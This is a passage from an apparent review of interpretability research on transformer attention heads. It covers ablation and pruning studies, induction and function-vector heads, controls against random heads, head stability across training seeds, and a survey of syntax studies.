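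Michel and colleagues also removed heads cumulatively, starting with those that least affected the model's error. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance suffered noticeably, but removing more made it drop sharply. The finding that most heads are dispensable therefore applies only to removing them one at a time.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more heads by letting the model adapt. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. An English–Russian model kept only 10 of its 48 encoder heads and lost 0.15 BLEU. Some of the remaining heads took over functions of the removed ones. For example, heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The result shows that the model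 can translate almost as well with few encoder heads, but the other 38 may still have been useful before it adapted.

The early studies disagree about whether a clear attention pattern is a sign that a head is important. When Voita and colleagues pruned heads from their models, those that attended to neighbouring words or followed grammatical relations were the last to be removed. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) examined two of BERT's 144 heads that stood out for linking words to the participants in the event or state they describe, such as "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated". They disabled each head by making it attend equally to all tokens, and accuracy did not fall on any of the language tasks they tested. Disabling certain other heads raised accuracy by up to 1.2 percentage points, though some gains are likely to occur by chance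 when 144 heads are tested.

The tasks may not have required the relation that the two heads seemed to track. The same problem affects the head that matches direct objects. Michel and colleagues removed each of BERT's heads in turn, so they must have removed that one, but they measured only how well BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another. BERT could have become worse at processing objects without a noticeable change in that score.

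Pruning is also an unreliable way to identify special heads. In Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky's *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020), the heads that survived pruning varied considerably with the random seed used in fine-tuning. After retraining, random selections of heads and feed-forward networks mostly performed as well as the selections left by pruning.

### Induction heads

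Ablation is more informative when researchers have a precise claim about what a head does. The best-known example of such a claim is the definition of an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. During the repetition, the head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time, and it makes the model more likely to predict that token next. Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict them from grammar or familiar phrases.

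Suppose the text so far is "cup river seven cup". The earlier pattern suggests "river" as the next word, and two heads in different layers work together to predict it:

1. In an earlier layer, a head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token. The vector at "river" now also records that "cup" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head gives the second "cup" a query that matches any token preceded by "cup". The key at "river" fits, so most of the attention goes there.
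3. The head's output carries information about "river" to the position of the second "cup", where it raises the probability of "river" as the next token.

The table shows the induction head's attention from the second "cup", with invented scores.

| Position | Token | Recorded preceding token | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cup | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | river | cup | 4 | 0.948 |
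| 3 | seven | river | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | cup | seven | 0 | 0.017 |

An induction head relies on information that an earlier layer adds, so an ordinary one-layer transformer can't have one. Olsson and colleagues tested this by letting each token's key include part of the previous token's key. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which ordinary one-layer models hardly managed.

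Olsson and colleagues also made the broader claim that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token, so a reduction of 1 nat multiplies that probability by about 2.7. In models with more than one layer, the difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats during a short period early in training, and induction heads appeared in the same period.

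The models' predictions changed in ways that fit this explanation. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursley" once the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

In small models without feed-forward networks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and relied mainly on the fact that induction heads formed in the same period that in-context learning improved. They acknowledge that another mechanism might have formed then and caused the improvement.

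### Learning from examples in the prompt

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean a different ability, performing a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. For instance, given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should continue with "late". In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether induction heads are responsible for this ability in 12 autoregressive models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output seems to represent the task.

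To find function-vector heads, researchers averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, as in "hot: short, tall: cold", so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. A head scored high if inserting its average output while the model processed the shuffled prompt made the correct answer more likely.

The top 2% of heads by this score did not overlap with the top 2% by induction score in seven models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads, so removing many induction heads would also remove some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed the strongest induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. They replaced each removed head's output with its average rather than zero, because later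 layers never receive an output of zero in normal use.

In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way harmed learning from examples about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads still harmed it a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects. However, in the larger models, removing induction heads changed Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss, more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The earlier claim therefore rested on a measure that does not reliably track how well a model learns from examples.

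The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on prompts with examples but selected induction heads by their attention on random tokens. They used separate tasks for selection and testing, which prevents a head from scoring well only because of one task but does not remove this advantage. The comparison between induction heads and random heads avoids the problem and is the stronger evidence against the original claim.

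Induction heads may still matter during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models also began to get better at learning from examples in the prompt. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of these had high induction scores earlier in training, which then fell, but no function-vector head became an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. To test this, researchers would have to suppress induction heads during training rather than ablate them in a finished model. Because a head's role can change, a label given to it at one stage of training may be wrong later.

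### Four tests of a head's role

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) separates four kinds of evidence that researchers often combine into a single claim about a head's role.

| Test | Procedure | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the head's output to zero and measure how much less likely the correct answer becomes | The model's performance depends on the head |
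| Decodability | Use a probe to identify the task from the head's output | Information about the task is readable there |
| Repair within the same prompt | After ablation, restore the head's original output at some positions only | The positions at which the model needs the head's contribution |
| Transfer to another prompt | Move the head's output from a prompt for one operation into a prompt for another | The output carries the operation in a form that works elsewhere |

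Quirke applied these tests to versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral with 7–8 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. The five tasks were arithmetic, comparing items, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates and clock times, with 25 prompts each. For every model and task, Quirke looked for heads whose removal harmed that task more than any other, and grouped the best five into a set. With a set of factual questions added, there were 18 combinations of model and task. In 13 of them, removing the chosen heads clearly affected their own task most, but in Mistral, removing the five "arithmetic" heads harmed another task just as much.

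The probes identified the task from the combined output of five heads with 76–93% accuracy, but they did at least as well on random heads from the same layers. As with amnesic probing, high probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a component has a special function.

### Moving addition into a subtraction prompt

The main example is Qwen's handling of clock times, with prompts that ask for the time a number of hours before or after a given time. When Quirke removed the five selected heads, the log-probability of the correct answer fell by 1.875 nats, meaning the probability fell by a factor of about 6.5. The largest drop on any other task was 0.486 nats.

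The most important of the five was 0-0, the first head of the first layer, since Quirke counts from 0. To find out when Qwen needs this head, Quirke restored its original output at some positions and calculated

repair = (damage − remaining damage) / damage

Restoring the output of 0-0 in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing that head, while restoring it only where Qwen produces the answer repaired 6%. For all five heads together, restoration in the prompt repaired 72%, which would reduce the loss of 1.875 nats to about 0.52. Qwen therefore needs 0-0 mainly while processing the question, but this does not show that the head represents whether to add or subtract.

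The transfer test checks this conclusion. Suppose the correct answer to the target prompt is 2 hours before 3:00, or 1:00, and the correct answer to the source prompt is 2 hours after 3:00, or 5:00. If head 0-0 carries the instruction to add, copying its output from the source into the target should make 5:00 more likely. In Quirke's experiment, transfers from addition to subtraction raised the log-probability of the source answer by 1.209 nats, which multiplies its probability by about 3.4. Without a control, this would look like a successful transfer of addition.

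For the control, Quirke copied the head's output from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target but was worded differently or had different details. Copying between two subtraction prompts can't turn subtraction into addition, yet it raised the source answer's score by 1.338 nats. If head 0-0 carried the operation, changing the operation should have had a clearly larger effect than keeping it, but the effect was 0.129 nats smaller (1.209 versus 1.338). Quirke also found that the scores of related wrong answers, and even of impossible or wrongly formatted ones, moved with the source answer's score. The head therefore carries general information about the source prompt, and its effect on the answer is no evidence that it carries addition.

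The head's position in the model makes this result less surprising. A head in the first layer can draw only on the tokens' initial vectors, because no earlier layer has processed them. Its output can include the word "after" together with the numbers around it, so copying that output probably also copies much of the source prompt's wording. Quirke describes the example as favourable, but 0-0 was unlikely to contain a separate instruction to add.

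Heads in later layers failed the transfer test too. In the table, a repair above 1 means the correct answer became slightly more likely than in the intact model.

| Model and task | Head | Repair from restoring the prompt | Change in the source answer after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, comparison | 8-11 | 0.95 | −0.210 nats |
| Llama, comparison | 6-4 | 1.04 | −0.015 nats |
| Mistral, comparison | 8-1 | 0.95 | +0.126 nats |
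| Mistral, dates | 25-12 | 1.02 | +0.001 nats |

Only head 8-1 shifted the answer noticeably in the expected direction. It raised the source answer relative to the correct one by 0.236 nats, but the control raised it more, by 0.279 nats.

In the repair test on Qwen's arithmetic prompts, restoring the output of head 23-12 at the answer repaired all the damage, while restoring it in the prompt repaired only 2%. This head therefore affects the production of the answer more than the choice of operation. In a larger test, removing the head made Qwen fail 11 of 120 arithmetic prompts it had previously got right, or about 9%. Removing it also caused a 10% loss on another task, mainly clock times, so the head is not specific to arithmetic.

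### What the failed transfers leave open

Quirke ran the full transfer test with controls on about 8 of the 15 model-task pairs, covering all three models and all five tasks. No head transferred an operation cleanly in any of the tested pairs. The results are averages without confidence intervals, so the test could have missed small effects.

A transfer could also fail because the method can't detect a transferable state, so Quirke tested the method in two cases where such a state was known to exist. In the first, Quirke added a function vector for comparison tasks to Qwen while it processed a prompt that left the task open, and the success rate rose from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the success rate stayed at zero with the same vector.

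The second case was a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit of the result. Quirke trained it with three seeds, and one of the resulting models formed a compact representation of the operation. Changing this representation made the model carry out the other operation in 94% of cases, up from 4%, while the strongest random change did so in 33%. The other two models had no strong representation of this kind, so they couldn't be used to check the result.

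Both positive results come from changing a token's whole vector, not the output of a single head. Neither shows that the method would detect an instruction that a head carries in a large model when the prompt explicitly asks for something else. Quirke therefore does not claim that transferable instructions are absent. The study also leaves out feed-forward networks, most combinations of heads and larger models.

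Transfer is also a demanding test because, when Quirke replaces one head's output, the other heads still process the word "before" in the target prompt. A head could be one of several that carry the operation and still be unable to override the rest. Transferring all five clock-time heads together did not help, since the source answer rose by 1.328 nats and the control by 1.600, but the operation might be spread over more than five heads. The failed transfers are therefore evidence against these heads carrying an instruction that works by itself, but much weaker evidence against them contributing to the choice of operation.

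Quirke also tested a direction in Qwen's vectors from which a probe could easily decode whether a problem of the form (a ± b) × c contained a plus or a minus. Adding this direction while Qwen generated its answer never produced the result of the other operation, in 32 attempts to switch plus to minus and 32 to switch minus to plus. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 11%. For one of the two switches, the intervention hardly affected the output, so that half of the result is weaker. Problems of the form (a ± b) + c gave the same result, but an attempt to repeat the test in Llama failed for technical reasons.

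### An ablation that removes the wrong numbers

Even the necessity test can fail because of a small programming error. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found one in existing code for removing heads from GPT-2. Each head has its own block of numbers until the layer multiplies the joined outputs by a learned matrix, after which every number can contain contributions from all heads. The faulty code set a block to zero after the multiplication, so it removed part of every head's contribution and left most of the intended head's in place.

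Suppose a layer has two heads that output one number each, 3 and 1. The matrix turns outputs a and b into the pair (a + 4b, 2a − b), so the layer's result is (7, 5).

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| None | (7, 5) |
| Remove head 1 before the multiplication | (4, −1) |
| Set the first number to zero afterwards | (0, 5) |
| Remove head 2 before the multiplication | (3, 6) |
| Set the second number to zero afterwards | (7, 0) |

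Huang compared the two methods on a task suited to induction heads. GPT-2 received four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. Across its 144 heads, the effects measured by the faulty method correlated at only 0.057 with those measured correctly. The five heads that seemed most important under one method were all different from the top five under the other. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001, and the two sets of five again had no heads in common.

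A study with this error would therefore identify heads that have little to do with the behaviour it examines. Michel et al. and Voita et al. describe methods that act on each head before the outputs mix, so their results should not be affected. Huang does not estimate how many other studies contain the error.

### Comparing selected heads with random ones

A correctly implemented ablation still needs a comparison, because removing any head can do some damage. Huang chose the five most important heads using half of the 200 examples and measured their effect on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 nats, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats across 1,000 random sets of five heads. It was 0.051 nats for random sets with as many heads from each layer as the selected set, a stricter control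 because some layers matter more than others for any task. No random set of either kind had as large an average drop as the selected heads.

Xu used the same kind of control on a model similar to GPT-2. Removing six selected heads lowered its accuracy at completing repeated sequences from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it to 10.6%, so a special role of the six can't explain the full drop of about 15 points. Xu relies on a single random set, and the 5.5-point drop it caused is large enough that other random sets should be tested too.

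A group of heads can also pass this control even if not every member is important. When Xu removed the six heads one at a time, removing each of the three induction heads lowered performance by 5–10 percentage points. Removing each of the other three, which attended to the previous token, lowered it by at most one point. Induction heads depend on information about previous tokens, so other heads may have supplied that information when one of the previous-token heads was missing.

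Huang measured log-probabilities because accuracy can miss an effect. GPT-2 solved 99.5% of the copying problems, and at that level the probability it assigns to correct answers can drop substantially without changing its answers. It solved none of the arithmetic problems used for comparison, so its accuracy there could not fall.

The arithmetic problems tested whether the selected heads matter specifically for copying. In GPT-2, removing these heads harmed copying by 0.139 nats more than arithmetic, but about 8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random sets matched it. In DistilGPT2, the difference was 0.492 nats, and no random set matched it. The selected heads in GPT-2 clearly affect copying, but they may be equally important for unrelated tasks.

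Three of GPT-2's five selected heads are in the first layer. An induction head needs information from an earlier layer, so these three can't be induction heads, even though removing them makes GPT-2 worse at an induction task. Huang therefore doesn't claim that the selected heads perform induction. The first-layer heads may provide basic information about the words, which heads in later layers need for copying and many other operations.

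## Whether retrained models develop the same attention heads

Huang's ablations identified five important heads in one trained copy of GPT-2. A copy trained with another seed would have heads with the same numbers, but not necessarily the same roles. To test whether retraining produces the same heads, researchers first have to decide which heads to compare and what counts as the same. Studies of the Pythia models found that heads attending to the previous token appear at about the same point in every training run, but in different positions in the network. Across more than 1,200 small models, attention patterns matched closely in the first layers and less closely in the middle ones.

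### Why head numbers do not carry over

A layer adds up the contributions of its heads, and the order of a sum makes no difference. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, use this form of the calculation:

MHA(X) = Σᵢ Aᵢ X Wⱽᵢ Wᴼᵢ

Here X contains the vectors of all tokens, Aᵢ is the attention pattern of head i, and Wⱽᵢ and Wᴼᵢ are its value and output matrices, as in Kobayashi and colleagues' formula. In the two-head example from the previous section, head 1 contributes (3, 6) and head 2 contributes (4, −1), for a total of (7, 5). If the two heads exchange all their matrices, the total is still (7, 5). Twelve heads can be ordered in about 479 million ways, all of which give the same model. Because training starts from random weights, which head takes on which role depends on chance.

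Layer numbers are more meaningful than head numbers. As *LEMON* (2026) points out, layers can't be swapped in this way, because each one processes the output of the one before. In models where groups of heads share some matrices, heads can be swapped only within a group.

Comparing raw weights doesn't reliably show whether two heads behave the same way. For example, doubling all of a head's queries and halving all its keys changes its weights but not its attention pattern. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that a head's behaviour depends only on two matrix products, one of the query and key matrices and one of the value and output matrices. Before researchers can merge separately trained models by averaging their weights, they have to work out which heads correspond. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) matched heads by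 correlating their outputs.

### Five ways in which heads can correspond

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five ways components of two models could correspond. The idea comes from neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by several properties because no two brains are wired identically.

| Correspondence | What the two models have in common |
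|---|---|
| Function | Both have heads that meet the same definition of a role, wherever those heads are |
| Timing | The heads appear after a similar amount of training |
| Position | The heads are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Relations | The heads interact with other components in the same way |
| Place in weight space | The heads' weights form similar geometric structures or lie in the same region |

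By this account, induction heads correspond in the first four ways. Trott considers a shared function the minimum requirement for calling two heads the same. The other correspondences can strengthen the case, and differences in them can be informative. For example, the same function might appear later in smaller models.

It is hard to tell from a model's position in weight space whether it has developed the same heads as another model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) examined a two-layer transformer in which removing either of two heads had almost no effect. These heads still accounted for much of the difference in weights between seeds, because nothing in training pushed their weights towards the same values. Two models can therefore have quite different weights even where they behave the same.

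Trott also argues that even if automated methods could find the relevant heads anew in every model, researchers would still need a way to describe what the models have in common. Comparing retrained models is also difficult in practice because developers rarely release several training runs of the same model. The Pythia family is an exception, and most of the evidence on the effects of random seeds comes from it.

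### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott tested timing and position on heads that attend to the previous token, which he calls 1-back heads. These are a favourable case because their behaviour is simple and clearly useful for predicting the next word. He used nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and examined 16 checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training). The text came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score is

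R = 1/(n − 1) × Σᵢ A(i, i−1)

where A(i, i−1) is the attention weight from token i to the token before it. The sum starts at the second token, since the first has no predecessor. If the weights in a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the score is 0.8.

At each checkpoint, Trott recorded the highest score of any head in the model. In all four sizes, this score began to rise sharply early in training, after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation across all models and checkpoints. The scores of models of the same size trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise at about the same time will correlate strongly, so the shared starting point of the rise is more informative than the correlations.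 The models also had the same training data, so the timing may differ in other model families.

Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and had higher maximum scores. Part of the difference in maximum scores could come from the number of heads, since Pythia-410M has 384 and Pythia-14M has 24. The highest of 384 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 24 even if the heads are otherwise alike.

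The heads' positions varied much more than their timing. In Pythia-14M, they usually appeared in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across the four sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, and later layers attended less to previous tokens on average. When Trott instead divided attention to the previous token by a token's attention to itself, the results for timing stayed essentially the same, but those for position changed.

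Trott measured only attention patterns and did not test what the heads contribute to predictions. The study therefore shows that these models develop heads with similar attention patterns at similar times, but we can only assume that those heads serve the same function.

### Heads that help to tell two meanings apart

A more specialised role might be harder to reproduce. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They measured how well the cosine distance between a word's two embeddings predicted people's ratings of how related the two uses were. At the end of training, the distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for Pythia-14M and 52% for Pythia-410M, while the corresponding figure for agreement between people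 was 64%.

In the main version of Pythia-14M, head 3-2 stood out. On average, 76% of its attention from the ambiguous noun went to the word that settled the noun's meaning, such as "marinated" in "marinated lamb". But the two words were always adjacent, so a head that attends to the previous token would do the same. Rivière and Trott therefore separated them, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 3-2 then attended mainly to "of", while head 3-1 still attended to "friendly". When a verb settled the meaning, as in "He swung the bat", the heads that attended to it were mostly in layer 6. Pythia-410M had several heads that passed both tests, including 1-14.

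Rivière and Trott confirmed by ablation that the two heads in Pythia-14M help the model predict the ratings. They set the heads' query and key matrices to zero, so the heads could no longer select tokens by content. The resulting loss, as a percentage of the intact model's ability to predict the ratings, was about 21 points larger than the loss from making the same change to two other heads in layer 3. In Pythia-410M, disabling six heads had only a tiny effect, which disappeared in the last layers, perhaps because other heads performed the same function.

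Rivière and Trott then repeated the search for heads in nine seeds of Pythia-14M. In every seed, attention to the decisive word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. They take this as a sign that models can reach the same ability through different mechanisms. However, the search used the original sentences, in which the two words are adjacent, and Trott had found previous-token heads in the same two layers, so the search may mostly have found previous-token heads. Repeating the "sort of" test in every seed would show whether each one has an equivalent of head 3-1.

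### Matching attention patterns across 1,210 models

Both studies began with a role and looked for heads that fitted it. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) instead compared every head's attention pattern with those of retrained models. They trained GPT-style autoregressive models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward networks, and used either the Adam or AdamW optimiser. They trained each of these 50 times. The other two were versions of the 12-layer GPT-2 small, one for each optimiser, each trained five times. All other training settings stayed the same within a configuration.

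To measure how stable a head is, they chose one run as the anchor and fed the same 100 prompts to all runs. The stability of head i in the anchor is

Sᵢ = 1/(N − 1) × Σₙ maxⱼ [ 1/|P| × Σₚ cos(Aᵢ(p), Aⱼⁿ(p)) ]

Here N is the number of runs, P is the set of prompts, and Aᵢ(p) is the head's attention pattern on prompt p, written as one long vector. Aⱼⁿ(p) is the pattern of head j in the same layer of another run, n. The formula averages the cosine over the prompts, takes the head with the highest average in each run, and then averages these best matches over all runs except the anchor. Since any head in the layer can be the best match, the numbering of the heads doesn't matter.

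Suppose that in one head from the anchor run, each token attends only to the previous token, except the first, which attends to itself. The table compares this head with three invented heads from a second run, using the four-token sentence "Maria lost her watch" and a 20-token sentence. When every token attends to only one token, the cosine is the share of tokens that attend to the same token in both heads.

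| Head in the second run | Cosine, 4 tokens | Cosine, 20 tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: every token attends to the first | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2: previous token, with one exception per sentence | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 3: every token attends to itself | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Head 2 is the best match, so the anchor head's stability for this run is 0.85. If its best match in a third run scores 0.65, its stability over both runs is 0.75.

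### A dip in the middle layers

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was generally widest in the 8- and 12-layer models. Their least stable layer was usually 40–80% of the way through the network.

This measure would count a head as unstable if it moved to a neighbouring layer when the model was retrained. For example, the previous-token heads in Pythia-14M appear in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Bali and colleagues therefore also searched for the best match across all layers. Stability rose only slightly and the dip remained, so movement between layers explains only a small part of it. Most heads still had their best match at a similar depth, though middle-layer heads more often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

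Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Bali and colleagues attribute this to greater variation in how tokens interact in longer prompts, but some decline is built into the measure. The first few tokens can attend to very few positions, so even unrelated heads have similar attention patterns at the start of a prompt. Two heads that put all of each token's attention on a randomly chosen available position would have an average cosine similarity of 0.46 for 5 tokens and 0.09 for 50. Stability scores are therefore comparable only for prompts of similar length. The dip across layers doesn't come from prompt length, because all layers processed the same prompts.

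To find out whether unstable heads matter, Bali and colleagues set each head's output to zero in the anchor run and measured the increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Within each layer, they correlated this increase with the heads' stability. The correlations tended to become more negative in later layers, where removing less stable heads tended to do more damage. They conclude that the least reproducible heads may be among the most important. The evidence is weak, since they describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and each is based on only 8 to 16 heads. Removing an unstable head may also do more damage because no other head in its layer is a close substitute.

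### Weight decay and the residual stream

Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was −0.84 in the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, but only −0.03 in one attention-only model. All eight 2-layer configurations had a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, which is unavoidable with only two data points, so they provide almost no evidence about the trend.

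Comparing the optimisers is a better test because it changes how the models are trained. AdamW includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Using AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with feed-forward networks and in all the attention-only models, but had little effect in the shallower models with feed-forward networks. Perplexity on held-out text hardly changed, so two training methods can produce models that predict text about equally well but differ in how reproducible their attention patterns are. AdamW is a common choice for language models, so the results for Adam alone may overstate how unstable the heads of widely used models are.

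Bali and colleagues also compared the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output, between runs. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar the vectors for different inputs are within each run and then compares these similarities between runs. Cosines between vectors from different runs would be meaningless, because each run can arrange the same information along different directions, but rotating all the vectors of one run doesn't change the CKA result. By this measure, the residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads. Bali and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why retrained models produce similar outputs despite having different attention patterns.

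That explanation is plausible, but CKA and the cosine between attention patterns are different scales, so a CKA of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.7 do not show that the residual stream is more stable than the heads. Applying CKA to the heads' outputs as well would allow a fairer comparison.

### What the stability score can miss

The stability score measures only where a head attends, and two heads can attend to the same words but affect the prediction in opposite ways. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes such a case in Pythia-160M, on a task where the model must name the person who receives something. Four heads attend to the recipient's name and make it more likely as the next word. Head 9-1 has similar attention patterns but makes the names it attends to less likely. If one training run produced a head of the first kind and another produced only a head like 9-1, the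 score could be high even though the two heads have opposite effects.

Heads that contribute little can also produce misleading matches. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine heads that may be inactive and point out that the first token often receives a large share of attention despite its limited meaning. Two heads that attend almost entirely to the first token would match nearly perfectly, whether or not they do anything useful.

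Taking the best match also raises the scores. If the cosines between unrelated heads were spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, their average would be 0.5, but the best of 8 would average 0.73 and the best of 16 would average 0.76. In this hypothetical case, a stability of 0.70 would be no evidence that the heads correspond. The real spread depends on the layer, so each layer needs its own baseline.

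Bali and colleagues report that heads in early and late layers resemble the other heads in their layer, while heads in middle layers are more distinct. When the heads in a layer are similar, almost any of them is a good match for a head from another run, so part of the high stability in early and late layers may come from redundancy. The lower stability in middle layers could then partly reflect more variety among heads within each model rather than larger differences between runs. Subtracting the average similarity between heads in the same layer from that layer's stability score would be a first step towards separating the two effects.

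The best-match rule also lets several heads share one counterpart. If the anchor has two previous-token heads and another run has only one, both get a perfect score. Li and Shen avoid this by pairing heads one to one, choosing the pairs with the smallest total difference. They compare the matrix products that determine each head's attention and output, so a head like 9-1 would be a poor match for the four heads with the opposite effect. They aligned the heads and other components of separately trained language models with 160 million parameters, then learned further adjustments that leave each model's behaviour unchanged. They could then average the models' weights with almost no increase in prediction error. Some of the difference between runs therefore disappears once the components are aligned. But prediction error is averaged over all kinds of text, so this result can't show that each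 pair of heads has the same role.

### One task in one head or in five

To compare functions directly, researchers have to intervene in every retrained model. He, Wu and colleagues did this in *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), using ten runs of Pythia-160M that differ only in seed. In their main task, the model should continue a text such as "Maria and Tom went to the shop, and Maria gave a watch to" with "Tom". Replacing the second "Maria" with "Tom" changes the correct answer to "Maria". They ran the model on one version of the text while copying in the outputs that a chosen set of heads produced at the last token of the other version. They counted the set as sufficient if the model then preferred the other version's answer in more than 90% of 1,000 pairs of prompts.

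All ten runs solved the task with 91–99% accuracy, but the smallest sufficient set differed:

| Heads in the smallest sufficient set | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 (smallest set found) | 1 |

The threshold exaggerates some of these differences, because a head that succeeds in 91% of cases counts as sufficient and one that succeeds in 89% does not. But the best single head changed the answer in 99.4% of cases in one run and only 23.6% in another, a difference that does not depend on the threshold. Retraining doesn't always produce this much variation. In five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that also differed only in seed, exactly two heads were sufficient every time, while GPT-2 small itself needed three.

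The heads that carry the answer also change within a single training run. In one Pythia run, the model's accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. He and colleagues could have attributed the task to one head at the peak, but no single head was sufficient later in the run.

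## What holds across models and languages in 337 studies of syntax

Findings about grammar in one model may not hold for another architecture or language, since even retraining the same model with a different seed can change which heads carry out a task. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Nora Graichen, Iria de-Dios-Flores and Gemma Boleda collected 337 studies of syntax in transformers to see what the results have in common. Most of the studies report that the models encode syntax, but much of the evidence comes from BERT and English. More specific claims have held up less well, including a well-known one about the order of BERT's layers.

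### How the reviewers selected and coded the studies

A systematic review states in advance how it finds, selects and codes studies, so that others can check the selection. Graichen and colleagues searched Google Scholar for combinations of terms such as "syntactic knowledge" and "transformer". They also followed the references in six earlier reviews and looked through later articles that cited those reviews. This produced 636 candidates. They excluded articles without experiments on syntax, studies of networks other than transformers, and studies of models with a separate encoder and decoder. The cut-off date was 31 July 2025.

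The reviewers recorded 32 properties of each study, such as the model, language, grammatical phenomenon and method. The database has 3,074 data points because many studies test several models or phenomena. The reviewers coded 28 properties by hand and used language models to help extract the other four. They checked every entry for two of these four and checked the other two in a sample of 50 papers, where the entries were 97% and 93% accurate.

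They did not have a second person repeat the coding, because in their view it only involved copying facts stated in the papers. That reasoning is convincing for a model's name, but deciding whether a study recovered syntax or had mixed results takes more judgement, so a second coder would have been useful there.

### What recurs

Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Of the 140 mechanistic studies, which examine internal components such as heads and neurons, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. Mechanistic studies that also use probes count in both groups, so the two percentages are not independent evidence.

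Probes for syntax most often worked best in the middle layers. The studies usually describe syntax as easier to detect there, not as missing from the other layers. This result comes from only 56 studies, and the reviewers note that the line between "middle" and "upper" layers is somewhat subjective.

The review also covers how well models' predictions follow grammar. On BLiMP, the benchmark of sentence pairs, the average score was 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. The median was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for quantifiers and for binding, which concerns what words like "himself" can refer to. Beyond such benchmarks, the reviewers collected 1,557 accuracy scores in 113 languages. Accuracy rose by about 6.5 percentage points with each step on a scale of how many digital resources a language has.

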